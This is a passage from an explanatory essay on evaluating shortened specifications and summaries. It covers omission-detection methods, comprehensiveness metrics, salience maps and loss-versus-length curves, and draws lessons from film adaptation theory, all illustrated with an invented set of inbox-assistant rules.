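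Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one in each pair contained the chosen fact and the other didn't. They report AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With four small open models, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640, although several of the text-comparison methods were the researchers' own approximations of published ones.

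The controls show that the effect comes from the chosen fact. When the researchers gave each source a replacement meant for another, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated piece of the source also did no better than chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it once, which suggests that an evaluator could skip inventing plausible alternatives.

But the method responds to wording as well as meaning. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source gave the right answer, but changing it to "straightforward", which means the same thing, reversed the ranking of the two summaries. Subtracting the effect of such harmless rewording lowered AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624, which removes most of the method's apparent advantage over simpler ones. This matters a great deal for summarisers that paraphrase.

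The method could also credit the short version with a rule that the text depends on but doesn't contain. In the inbox example, if the source said "you may delete anything without asking me", the phrase "the deletions I approved" would probably become less likely, so the method could count R4 as included. Until someone tests the method on rules like this, it is best used to choose which units a person should check first.

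### Three ways to measure comprehensiveness

Many evaluators want a single number for how much survived. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three automatic ways to get one. They judged answers to questions against a set of background texts, and every method gave the same kind of score:

comprehensiveness = relevant facts covered ÷ (relevant facts covered + relevant facts missing).

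This is coverage without weights, although a filter first removes facts that have little to do with the question.

- The entailment method splits the answer and the background texts into single statements and checks which statements follow from which.
- The question method writes questions about the texts, answers them from the background texts and from the answer being judged, and compares the results.
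- The end-to-end method gives one model everything and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

In a manual check of 50 outputs, the end-to-end method, which is the simplest, was fully correct on 88 percent, compared with 66 percent for the question method and 48 percent for the entailment method. The entailment method probably did worse because it compares statements without their context. Because it checks the source's statements against each other as well as against the answer, it would also need 349,500 comparisons for a specification with 500 statements and a summary with 100.

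The end-to-end prompt has more in common with Fox and colleagues' successful prompt than with the judges that failed, because it has the model list facts instead of giving an overall verdict. Its success with a single call therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their results. It did less well on a second dataset with long background texts, where the question method beat it with three of the five models tested. Dejl and colleagues read some of the results for one of those models and found that the end-to-end method sometimes failed to match statements that meant the same thing in different words. The question method's accuracy also varied much less from model to model. It is probably the safer choice of the two for a long specification.

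### How a coverage score can mislead

The same text can get different scores depending on how finely the evaluator divides the source. In Dejl and colleagues' study, one model's answers averaged 0.83 with the end-to-end method and 0.71 with the question method, probably because the question method counted more small facts. In the inbox version with R1, R2 and R3, splitting the weekly report into five units and keeping them all would raise coverage from 43 to 64 percent without adding any information. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same list of units. A weighted tree like PaperBench's prevents this inflation.

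An average score can hide a missing rule as easily as it hides a false claim. In Fox and colleagues' test, clean notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. On a subset of the notes, flagging those with a low average found 7.6 percent of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6 percent. Both methods used the same verdicts and raised false alarms on 2.1 percent of clean notes. Weighted coverage has the same problem. R4 carries 24 percent of the weight in the inbox example, but an equally vital rule in a specification with 500 units might carry less than 1 percent. The evaluator should list the important missing units next to the score.

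Repetition makes losses harder to see, as it did in the doctors' notes. Specifications often state a rule once in full and mention it again in passing, so a check of the whole text will find the passing mention even if the full statement is gone. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately, which would show when a rule is missing from the section where people expect it. This is worth doing if different developers will each read only their own section. It matters less for an agent that reads the entire short version, as long as the surviving statement is complete.

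The most common false alarm is a legitimate omission. When Fox and colleagues changed the pipeline to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59 percent of the flawed notes but also flagged 35.7 percent of the clean ones, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts. The cruder method, which checked about 62 facts per consultation without grading their importance, flagged 98.7 percent of clean notes. The problem would be worse for a shortened specification, because its length budget guarantees omissions. Without weights and a ceiling, even a perfect detector would list many units that the system was right to drop.

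Past summaries can supply some of this information when nobody has time to write weights. Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a system on summaries that clinicians had written before language models were in wide use. It learned which sentences of a medical record clinicians tend to include, and it reports any that a new summary doesn't cover. For 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method built on language models. A company with an archive of shortened requirements could try the same approach, but the system would also learn the habits of the company's writers and might miss a kind of rule that they had always left out by mistake.

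### When there is no fuller source

Sometimes the full specification has a gap, or the evaluator has only the short version. *SLR-EVAL* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI agents on 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux and Python. Each agent received a proposal as first submitted, along with the project's code and earlier proposals, and had to find the problems and suggest changes. The researchers compared the agents' answers with what the project's expert reviewers had raised at the time.

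One proposal was for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. It let an application divide its processes into groups, and each group would start only when there was room for all its processes. The proposal didn't specify whether one group could start if there was no room for another. Two programmers could have followed it and built systems that behaved differently in that case.

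Gaps like this made up 58 percent of the problems the experts identified. On average, the agents met only 22.8 percent of the criteria about omissions, a lower share than for ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that wouldn't work. That average includes some weak models, but even the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 0.447 out of 1 across all types of problem. Agents also got no credit for finding real gaps the experts had missed.

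These agents had a harder task than someone checking a summary, because there was no fuller version that stated the missing requirement. They had to work out what a complete proposal would say. An evaluator who has lost the original specification must do the same, so whoever shortens a specification should keep the full version, even if no agent or developer will read it again.

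## Measuring what a model drops as the budget shrinks

The checks so far cover only one length. Many systems have to work at several, and a rule kept in a 70-word version may be missing from a 50-word one. An evaluator can test for this by having the system shorten the same specification to a series of word budgets and recording what it drops at each step.

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* to study what language models treat as important. They had models summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, starting from the full text each time, and traced which questions each summary still answered. They assumed that a model short of space drops the least important content first, so a question that even the 10-word summary answers would rank high among the model's priorities.

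Each question applies to a whole type of document, such as "What treatments did the trial compare?" for reports of clinical trials. A model answers the question from the full document, and the answer is then a list of single claims. The answerability of question t from summary s is

f(t, s) = (1/|Aₜ|) · Σ e(a, s), summed over every claim a in Aₜ.

Here Aₜ is the set of claims in the full answer, |Aₜ| is the number of those claims, and e(a, s) is 1 if the summary entails claim a and 0 if it doesn't. One trial compared 100 mg of the diabetes drug DBPR108 with 100 mg of sitagliptin and a placebo. That makes five claims, counting each dose separately. A summary that mentions only DBPR108 and the placebo supports two of them, so its answerability is 2/5, or 0.4.

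Trienes and colleagues call a table of these scores a content salience map. This one has invented scores for a single trial.

| Question | 200 words | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What condition did the trial treat? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What treatments did it compare? | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| What was its design? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| How many patients joined each group? | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
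| Average | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The real maps for trials had a similar shape. The condition consistently scored well even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

The order in which a model drops details is only a rough guide to their priority, because their length also affects what gets dropped. For example, someone who inferred priorities from the best 50-word version of the inbox instructions would wrongly rank bullet points above grouping by sender.

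GPT-4o wrote the questions after reading summaries by three of the models, so the questions are also unlikely to cover a topic that all three always omitted.

### Consistent models, unconvinced experts

Trienes and colleagues tested 13 models on 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from language technology papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. Eighteen experts, including three physicians for the trials, rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

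Across five runs, each model's summaries contained largely the same claims, with an agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking of questions had an average correlation of 0.98 between runs, but a baseline that picked text at random reached 0.92, probably because almost any extract answers some questions better than others. The models also largely agreed with each other, and those from the same family weren't consistently closer than the rest.

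What the summaries kept correlated only weakly with what the experts rated as important, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.22 for the random baseline. Some of this reflects disagreement among the experts, whose ratings in astrophysics correlated at only 0.16 with each other. But the physicians agreed moderately well about trials (0.46), and the summaries still averaged 0.25 there, below the random baseline's 0.31. Meetings were the exception, with several models reaching 0.51 to 0.59, almost as high as the experts' agreement with each other (0.60).

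When Trienes and colleagues had the models rate the same questions directly, the ratings correlated with what the summaries kept at only 0.33 on average, and at most 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' fairly well (0.53), but its summaries didn't (0.25). This is more worrying for an evaluator, because the ratings would suggest that the summaries follow the experts' priorities more closely than they do. In one example, physicians rated a trial's statistical results 5 out of 5 and the model rated them 4, but the results scored only 2.5 for answerability in the summaries, converted to the same scale. The trial's recommendations scored 4.6 for answerability, though physicians rated them 2.

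Models' reports of their own priorities can be partly accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to weigh the attributes of a choice in random proportions. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. That correlation is a poor basis for trusting a model's statement that it will keep a particular rule, so an evaluator has to have the model shorten a text and check what it keeps.

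### Newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. In the closest follow-up, *What Matters to an LLM?* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues had seven somewhat newer models summarise news articles and chats at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words. They scored each word by how many of the ten summaries contained it. The models again resembled each other, though this time models from the same family were more alike, especially on news. Summaries by people fell between the models and older methods such as counting word frequencies.

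Models may agree on what to keep because they have found what matters or because they share a bias. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They limited the answers to between 50 and 200 words and recorded which arguments remained. All eight models prioritized socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, although Grok 4's economic lean was small enough to be uncertain. If an evaluator had used one of these models to check another's selection, this shared lean would have looked like a consensus. Likewise, if two systems drop the same rule from a specification, their agreement isn't evidence that its author would have dropped it.

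*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) provides some evidence in the models' favour. It compared models' choices with passages that people had highlighted on 120 web pages. When GPT-5.4 kept a fifth of the sentences, it kept 38.4 percent of those that readers highlighted most and 19.9 percent of others with a similar length and position. On the pages where a comparison was possible, the gap was 18.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 23.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 18.2 for a single human reader predicting what the others highlighted.

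Nakayashiki and Watanabe work for the company behind the highlighting tool, and they don't claim to have explained the difference from the earlier result. One possible reason is that they asked models to rank sentences by importance, which is closer to the direct ratings that also matched people better than the summaries did. The prompt's wording also mattered. The gap was 15.8 points when they asked which sentences were important to keep and 7.4 when they asked what a typical reader would highlight. Matching a crowd of web readers is also a different standard from matching the author of one specification.

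Telling the model what the short version is for makes a bigger difference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GACC-Bench*, had models shorten documents and agents' working histories to 5 or 10 percent of their length, then had another model answer questions from the result. At 5 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol's versions supported correct answers to 41 percent of the questions when it knew the user's goal, 15 percent when it didn't, and 9 percent when it was given a different goal for the same document. The order was the same for all six models in this comparison at both lengths. An evaluator should therefore test a system with the instructions it will get in real use, because results without a stated goal are weak evidence of how it performs with one.

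### Plotting loss against length

*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) plots such results as a curve, with the summary's length on the horizontal axis and the loss, the share of questions it can no longer answer, on the vertical axis. With partial answers, the loss is 1 minus the average answerability. The invented map gives losses of 6, 31, 54, 65 and 70 percent as the summary shrinks from 200 words to 10. A lower curve is better. The curve describes one system, whereas the theoretical rate-distortion function sets a limit for every possible summariser.

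Claypoole and colleagues also draw a smoothed version of the curve, which shows the lowest loss achieved at each length *or any shorter one*. This suits a user who can pick a shorter summary if it is better. An evaluator should also keep the original points, because the smoothed curve hides cases where a system did worse with a larger budget.

The horizontal axis can show either the budget or the number of words the system actually wrote. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's experiment, every model wrote less than its limit on average. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 and Grok 4 only 280. Claude's answers covered more arguments, but most of the difference disappeared among answers of similar length. Plotting against actual length shows how well a system selects. A user who has set a budget will care more about the plot against the budget, which also reflects the words the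 system left unused.

### The inbox instructions at four budgets

To apply the method to a specification, the evaluator replaces the questions with requirement units and their final weights. The loss is 1 minus weighted coverage, and the ceiling at each budget sets the lowest possible loss. Suppose two systems shorten the 100-word inbox instructions as follows.

| Budget | System A keeps | Loss | System B keeps | Loss | Lowest possible |
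|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 words | R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 | 8% | R1, R4, R5, R6, R7 | 24% | 8% |
| 50 words | R1, R2, R3 | 49% | R1, R4, R5, R6 | 30% | 30% |
| 35 words | R1, R2 | 59% | R1, R4 | 49% | 49% |
| 20 words | R1 | 73% | R1 | 73% | 73% |

System A makes the best possible selection at 70 words, but at 50 it drops R4 (delete nothing until told to) while keeping R3 (the weekly report). A test at 70 words alone would not reveal this error. System B makes no mistakes at 50 words or below, but at 70 it spends 30 words on bullet points and background that could have covered grouping by sender and the weekly report.

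Real systems vary from run to run, so the evaluator should test each budget several times and record how often each unit survives. A simple pass mark can mislead. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan classed an argument as "core" if a model included it in at least three of five runs at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Between 13 and 22 percent of arguments qualified, depending on the model. Requiring four runs out of five cut that to between 7 and 17 percent and changed the order of the models considerably. For a rule like R4, the survival rate is more useful than a pass mark, since a rule that disappears in one run out of five is not safe.

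### When two curves cross

The curves for systems A and B cross somewhere between 50 and 70 words, so neither is better at every length. If the user always needs 50 words, B is the better choice. If the budget varies, the evaluator can weight the loss at each length by how often that length will occur. If every job allows either 50 or 70 words, A has the lower average loss when more than 54 percent allow 70.

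That average is irrelevant if R4 is non-negotiable. A keeps R4 only at 70 words, while B keeps it down to 35, and both drop it at 20. Next to the curve, the evaluator should report the smallest budget at which the model keeps each non-negotiable rule.

A crossing can also be noise. On GACC-Bench, GPT-6.1-Sol led GPT-6-Astra by 42.9 to 42.4 percent at the 5 percent budget and trailed it by 56.4 to 57.4 percent at the 10 percent budget. With 2,571 questions, these leads amount to about 11 and 26 answers, and each model shortened each text only once per goal and budget. The crossing disappears under a stricter measure, the share of goals for which every question was answered correctly. Astra led by 6.0 to 5.4 percent at the smaller budget, and the two tied at 14.8 percent at the larger one. With the full text, the share was 96.8 percent.

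Larger differences appear when the evaluator separates types of content. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether short versions preserved every statement needed to answer a query. Increasing the budget from half the default to double raised the success rate of the three strongest general models by an average of 32.8 percentage points, but that of the three weakest by only 3.9. BRIEF-Pro, a model built for compression, gained 55.7 points where it had to keep one chain of facts with a condition attached. It gained at most 1.2 points where it had to keep two parallel chains or several perspectives, evidently because more room doesn't help a system that fails to recognise which statements belong together.

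*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a study of memory in language models, argues that compression discards exact values, edge cases and exceptions first. If a system behaves that way, a single curve dominated by tasks could look good at a budget where most of the exceptions are already gone. This is a reason to draw separate curves for a specification's tasks, side constraints and exceptions.

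## What film adaptation studies say about faithfulness when the form changes

All the checks so far compare one text with another. But a requirements document often becomes a diagram, a set of screens or a working prototype, and an evaluator can't search those for a requirement's wording. Film adapters have the same problem, and they also have limited running time. Feature films usually run for 90 to 180 minutes (Harold 2018, *The Value of Fidelity in Adaptation*), and most novels and plays would take far longer to act out. Kenneth Branagh's 1996 *Hamlet*, the only film of the play with all the dialogue, lasts just over four hours.

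Scholars have argued since the 1950s about what it means for a film to be faithful to a book, and most now think this is the wrong question. Their reasons are as useful to an evaluator as the methods they reject.

### Events that turn the story and events that fill it in

In *Image–Music–Text* (1977), the French critic Roland Barthes sorts the parts of a story by their function. He calls an action a cardinal function, or nucleus, if it opens, continues or closes an alternative that affects what happens next. When the telephone rings in James Bond's office, Bond can answer it or not, and his choice changes the story. Between the ring and the answer, he might walk to the desk or put down a cigarette. Barthes calls these filling actions catalysers. A catalyser needs a nucleus to attach to, but a nucleus can stand without catalysers. Similarly, in the inbox example, R1 (suggest emails to delete)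 can stand without R5 (never suggest the bank's mail), but R5 needs R1.

A nucleus is defined by the risk it carries for the story, so it can look trivial. Catalysers also matter, because removing one changes how the story is told, for example by reducing the suspense, even though the story stays the same.

Barthes adds two kinds of unit that aren't steps in the action. An index points to a character, a mood or an idea. For example, the number of telephones in Bond's office, four, doesn't affect the call but suggests a powerful organisation behind him. An informant is a plain fact, such as someone's exact age. Indices are hard to check one by one because several details may point to the same thing, so any one of them can be cut, but not all.

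Brian McFarlane's *Novel to Film* (1996) used Barthes's distinctions to compare novels with their adaptations. McFarlane wanted to replace critics' personal impressions with something more systematic, according to *Rethinking Formal-Cultural and Textual-Contextual Divides in Adaptation Studies* (2014). He separates what a film can transfer from what it has to adapt. A film can show the story's events because they don't depend on words, but the film-maker has to find equivalents for tone and point of view, which do. For instance, Dickens describes a clerk in *Great Expectations* as having a wooden face, imperfectly chipped out with a blunt chisel. McFarlane observes that this description seems very visual but contains little physical detail, and that its effect comes from the language.

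Events can have equivalents too. In the novel *Goldfinger*, an associate gives Bond a master key so that he can search an opponent's room. In the film, Bond laughingly takes a set of keys from a willing chambermaid. Her keys are a functional equivalent, a different element that serves the same purpose, because Bond gets into the room either way. Barthes notes that the change also shows Bond's charm and success with women. An evaluator who checked only whether Bond still gets in would miss this addition.

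### *Atonement* as a worked example

Ian McEwan's novel *Atonement* (2001) and Joe Wright's film of it (2007) show how far this method goes. Bolton describes the plot in *The Rhetoric of Intermediality*. In 1935, thirteen-year-old Briony Tallis misunderstands a scene by a fountain between her sister Cecilia and Robbie, the cleaner's son. That night she tells the police that Robbie assaulted her cousin. He goes to prison, then joins the army and reaches Dunkirk in 1940. Briony becomes a nurse, finds the couple together in London and promises to withdraw her accusation.

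The book then ends with a diary entry from 1999. Briony, now an elderly novelist, has written everything the reader has just read, and she invented the reunion. Robbie died at Dunkirk and Cecilia a few months later in London.

| Part of the novel | Kind | What a film can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Briony accuses Robbie | Nucleus | Show it |
| Incidents on Robbie's walk to Dunkirk | Mostly catalysers | Cut many of them, at some cost to pace and mood |
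| The heat on the day of the accusation | Index | Suggest it through light, sound and costume |
| The fountain copies one in Rome's Piazza Barberini | Informant | Apparently, drop it |
| The diary reveals that Briony wrote the rest | Nucleus, but its effect depends on the form | Show the facts and find an equivalent for the effect |

The fountain matters more than it seems to. Later in the novel, an editor sends Briony a letter rejecting an early version of her story and points out that she has put the Roman fountain in the wrong square. A reader who remembers that the earlier chapter named the right square can work out that the chapter is Briony's corrected draft. Bolton sees the letter as part of McEwan's preparation for the ending. Someone classifying the book's details one at a time, without knowing the ending, would have cut the fountain. Similarly, a definition on page 3 of a requirements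 document can look like background until a rule on page 90 depends on it.

Bolton finds that Wright's film of *Atonement* changes nothing significant in the plot. But the diary in the novel surprises readers partly because they have been holding Briony's book, which a film audience doesn't have. In the film, the elderly Briony tells the truth in a television interview. The interview conveys the same facts, but critics disagree about whether it has the same effect.

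### Faithful to the story or to the theme

Harold's distinction between faithfulness to story and faithfulness to theme helps explain the disagreement. A film is faithful to a book's story to the degree that it leads its audience to imagine the same events in the same order. It is faithful to the theme if it preserves the book's general subjects, such as guilt or forgiveness, which reach beyond its characters.

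*Troy* (2004) follows the main events of Homer's *Iliad*, with a smaller cast and an added romance. *O Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2000) opens with lines from the *Odyssey* but tells a story about populism and racism in the American South during the Depression. The Coen brothers, who made it, admitted they had never read the poem. *Troy* seems the more faithful film, yet few people would call it the better one. Harold concludes that keeping the original's story isn't usually an artistic merit. The work is mostly deciding what to cut, and people who abridge novels get little artistic praise.

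Keeping a theme takes more invention, because the techniques that express it in prose may not exist in film. Patricia Highsmith's novel *Strangers on a Train* is about doubles and betrayal, which Hitchcock conveyed with lines and movements that cross within the frame. He also changed the story considerably.

For *Atonement*, Harold relies on a review by A. O. Scott, who thought the film had lost the novel's main theme, the attempt to overcome guilt and the limited power of art to make up for real harm. Harold suggests that Wright might have kept more of this theme by presenting the film as the work of Briony, making her a student film-maker instead of the writer she is in the novel. An evaluator counting story units would mark the film down for that change, even if it brought the film closer to the novel's theme.

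Even a shared theme doesn't guarantee a shared message. Robert Heinlein's novel *Starship Troopers* celebrates military patriotism, and Paul Verhoeven's film satirises it. Both are about patriotism and militarism, so someone comparing only their themes would judge the film faithful. Harold, following the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, separates a theme, which is only a subject, from a thesis, which a work puts forward as true. A specification's thesis matters more than its themes. Deletion is a theme of the inbox instructions, so an assistant that deletes everything is faithful to the theme but not to the thesis that the user decides what to delete.

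Harold values fidelity to theme because it takes skill. That reason doesn't apply to specifications, because the user wants R4 (delete nothing until told to) kept however easy it is to keep. But the idea that a system can preserve the individual requirements and still defeat their purpose does carry over.

### The case against fidelity

Harold describes the academic literature on adaptation as almost uniformly opposed to judging films by fidelity. Thomas Leitch, one of the best-known critics of that standard, argues in *Twelve Fallacies in Contemporary Adaptation Theory* (2003) that fidelity is unattainable, undesirable and "theoretically possible only in a trivial sense". A source will always be better at being itself than any adaptation can be, so the comparison is unfair.

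Leitch's clearest case is Gus Van Sant's 1998 remake of *Psycho*, which Van Sant had promised would follow Hitchcock's film line by line and shot by shot. Critics treated every remaining difference as a betrayal, even the casting of Julianne Moore, a better actress than the one she replaced. Leitch says the only perfectly faithful remake would have been a re-release of the original, and even that could affect a later audience differently. A standard that only a copy can fully meet is little help in judging what makes an adaptation good. Leitch suspects that it survives because teachers trained in literature favour the older text.

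Robert Stam objects to the idea that a film has an original to be faithful to. In *Beyond Fidelity* (2000), he describes novels and films as part of an endless process of recycling and transformation "with no clear point of origin". He later pointed out that even John Ford's fairly straightforward film of *The Grapes of Wrath* differs automatically from the novel, because someone had to compose, light and edit every shot. A film may also criticise its source, popularise it or move it to another culture. Stam thinks such changes can be the purpose of making the film, though a critic who measures fidelity would count them as losses.

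The objection that matters most to an evaluator is Venuti's, in *Adaptation, Translation, Critique* (2007). He argues that critics who judge a film's fidelity are comparing it with an interpretation of the book, often the established one, and usually don't notice. The ideas that guide an interpretation, which he calls "interpretants", include a view of the genre, a political position and an accepted reading. Film-makers use them to make an adaptation, and critics use their own to judge it. He says Stam makes the same mistake by measuring films against a political reading of the novel.

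Even spotting a difference between a novel and its film takes interpretation. McEwan's *The Comfort of Strangers* never names Venice, although readers gradually recognise it from its canals and bridges. Paul Schrader's film opens with a sunset on the Grand Canal and postcard-like views. Venuti argues that the two openings have similar effects, because both make the place seem familiar, even conventional, though a simple count of differences would record an addition in the film. A critic can see this equivalence only after deciding what effect the missing name has in the novel.

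Critics' readings of *Atonement* support Venuti's view. Scott found that the film lost the novel's moral theme, but Bolton finds that Wright moved it. In Bolton's reading, the novel condemns Briony for what she did as a character and an author, while the film directs that condemnation at viewers who had become invested in the happy ending. The two critics disagree about the purpose of the novel's ending, not about what happens in the film.

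### Replies to the objections

In *On the Appreciation of Cinematic Adaptations* (2010), Paisley Livingston accepts much of this but still defends comparison. He defines an adaptation as a work that deliberately and openly imitates many of its source's characteristic features while diverging in other respects. Appreciating it *as an adaptation* therefore requires asking what it kept and what it changed. This doesn't make fidelity a merit. Livingston thinks Roman Polanski's *Tess* improves on Hardy's novel in how Tess discovers that her letter has gone unread, an improvement viewers can see only by comparing the two. He also denies that a film can be faithful in every respect, so he doesn't use Leitch's perfect copy as a standard.

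Livingston's argument counters the claim that fidelity is irrelevant, but it doesn't settle how to compare works in different media. Bolton proposes comparing each work's effects on its audience, including the feelings and moral judgements it invites, rather than formal features such as first-person narration. Two works can have similar effects without sharing formal features, and sharing those features doesn't guarantee similar effects. He also argues that dismissing fidelity because all texts borrow from other texts overlooks what is special about adaptation, which is its relationship with one particular source.

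This answers Stam's "automatic difference" well, since a change of lighting or wording counts only if it changes the effect. It answers Venuti less well, because someone still has to decide what effect the author designed, and Bolton's own account of *Atonement* is one interpretation, even if he argues for it openly. Venuti still allows comparison, though. He considers equivalence a real relationship between a film and its source, and asks critics to recognise the interpretation they bring to it.

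Leitch complains that perfect fidelity is impossible, but the attainable score doesn't require it. The score does require a comparison with the best possible version, and nobody knows how to calculate the best possible film of a novel. When the form changes, an evaluator can still judge whether each requirement survived, but may have to do without an exact upper limit on the score.

### Automated comparisons

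Software can now make some of these comparisons. In *Analyzing Film Adaptation through Narrative Alignment*, Pial, Salim and colleagues (2023) matched paragraphs of books with paragraphs of film scripts that had similar meanings. They counted a section of a book as retained if at least half its paragraphs had a match. For 18 adaptations that critics had judged for faithfulness, the share of the book retained had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the critics' verdicts. Across 40 adaptations, sections with dialogue were significantly more likely to be retained.

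The correlation is quite strong for such a simple measure, and suggests that critics who call a film faithful often mean that it kept a lot of the book. But the method would probably give a low score to *Memento*, because the film adds most of its events and nearly all its named characters, even though Harold considers it very faithful to the themes of the short story behind it.

Newer systems generate the adaptation as well. Zuo, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FilmWorld*, built a set of AI agents that turn a story into an animated film, and a test called FilmEval that grades the result. It has three measures of fidelity to the source:

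- How much the film avoids invention. A plausible extrapolation is allowed, but a detail that doesn't fit the story or conflicts with it isn't.
- Whether causes, order and responsibility for actions stay consistent with the source.
- How many details from a checklist of events, actions, relationships, dialogue and settings appear in the film.

FilmWorld averaged between 92 and 95 out of 100 on these measures at each of three difficulty levels, while the best of five other systems averaged between 84 and 87. These scores are weak evidence of how well a system chooses what to keep when it must cut a lot, because the task is limited to sources of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 English words, for films of 5 to 30 minutes, which need far less cutting than a novel. The test covers only 15 texts, and none of the three measures covers theme. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the language model in every system and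 the judge, so a misreading of a story could go into a film and then pass the check.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Movie2Game-Bench*, come closer to what an evaluator of prototypes needs, although they start from films instead of books. They had 14 models turn each of 22 films into a browser game and checked the games against 658 items from the films. Each item leaves open how the game should work. If the plot depends on evidence, for example, the player might inspect objects, compare testimony or choose a line of inquiry.

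For plot, emotional development and scenes that could become gameplay, the judges score an item's presence separately from what the player can do with it:

score = presence × (0.1 + 0.9 × interaction).

Both values can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The film *F1* has a late-race sequence with driving, a pit stop, a repair and a recovery. A game that retold all of it accurately in text would score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A game that kept only part of it but let the player drive would get full marks for interaction and score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. To award full marks for interaction, a judge must point to a moment of play and quote the code behind it, so a feature that exists only in the model's plan gets no credit.

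The best-made games weren't the most faithful. GPT-6-Astra had the highest average for general quality, 82.0 out of 100, but scored 26.9 for adaptation. Gemini-4-Argon had the highest adaptation score, only 36.0, and ranked tenth for quality. All 14 models did worst at including the scenes that could have become gameplay. Those scenes averaged 37.9 for presence, compared with 54.8 for iconic places, objects and sounds. A prototype could fail in the same way if it included the client's logo and familiar screens but few of the operations behind them.

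Venuti's objection applies to this test too. Models from three families extracted the items, Claude Opus 5.5 merged them into the final list, and Opus and GPT-6.1-Sol judged the games. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.91, but their agreement doesn't show that the list contains what matters in each film. Ten people also played the games, but they rated the experience of playing and didn't compare the games with the films item by item.

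### Where specifications differ from novels

Like Venuti's critics, anyone who scores a prototype against "the author's intent" has only an interpretation of the source to compare it with. Writing down the priorities lets others see that interpretation but doesn't prove it right. Unlike the argument about *Atonement*, which McEwan's opinion wouldn't end, a disagreement about a specification can often be settled by asking the client what a requirement is for. The answer usually decides the matter, at least from then on.

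Leitch's argument that a source is always better at being itself has less force here, because a prototype isn't a rival to its requirements document. A novel is complete without a film, but people write specifications so that someone will turn them into something else. In this respect, a specification is more like a screenplay. Leitch observes that few people read screenplays for pleasure, and that their gaps are there for the cast and crew to fill.

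The comparison with film stops working when a specification is binding and other people rely on it. Verhoeven could reverse Heinlein's message and make an interesting film, but a developer who reverses a requirement has broken an agreement. Functional equivalents become riskier too. Suppose a specification requires a shop's software to send payments to a bank in cents. If a prototype sends 12 to mean twelve dollars, the bank's system will charge 12 cents. The specification may still be ambiguous in places, but nobody can defend this version as a fresh interpretation. Before accepting an equivalent, an evaluator should ask who else depends on the exact form of the requirement and whether they have agreed to the change.

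### Questions for judging a prototype or a diagram

Suppose a designer turns the inbox instructions into a prototype and a flow chart. An evaluator could ask the following questions about each.

- *What does the requirement cause or prevent, and what does that job now?* In the prototype, R4 might become a Delete button that stays grey until the user selects an email. In the flow chart, it might be a decision marked "Approved?", where only the "yes" arrow leads to deletion. Neither contains the original words.

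- *Does the requirement work, or does the new form only mention it?* A notice saying "We always ask first" doesn't stop the assistant from deleting anything. Xie and colleagues' formula would give the notice 0.9 of R4's 9 points, but for a side constraint that doesn't work, zero is more sensible. The evaluator should try to delete an email without approval, or trace every path in the flow chart that ends in deletion.

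- *Can the new form express it at all?* A mock-up with no real mailbox can't show that emails stay where they are. A flow chart has no natural place for R7, the background about old newsletters. The form forces these omissions, and a larger budget wouldn't help, so a requirement that still matters should go in a note attached to the prototype or diagram.

- *What did the change of form add?* The instructions don't say whether the assistant should exclude the bank's emails before or after grouping the rest by sender, but a flow chart has to show some order. Like Bond's chambermaid, the addition may suggest something the source didn't. The designer should label such choices, or a developer may treat them as requirements.

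- *Do the surviving requirements still achieve their purpose together?* Imagine a screen with 300 suggested deletions, grouped by sender, with no emails from the bank. Every box is already ticked, and there is one large button marked "Approve". This prototype satisfies R1, R2, R4 and R5 one by one, but most users would press the button without reading the list, and the assistant would in effect decide what goes.

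- *Would someone with a different reading of the source reach the same verdict?* An evaluator who thinks R4 exists to prevent permanent loss might accept an assistant that deletes emails immediately but keeps them in the trash for 30 days. A user who wrote R4 to keep control of the inbox would reject it. As with the weights, the evaluator should settle what the rule is for before opening the prototype.

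## Judging agents that summarise their own instructions

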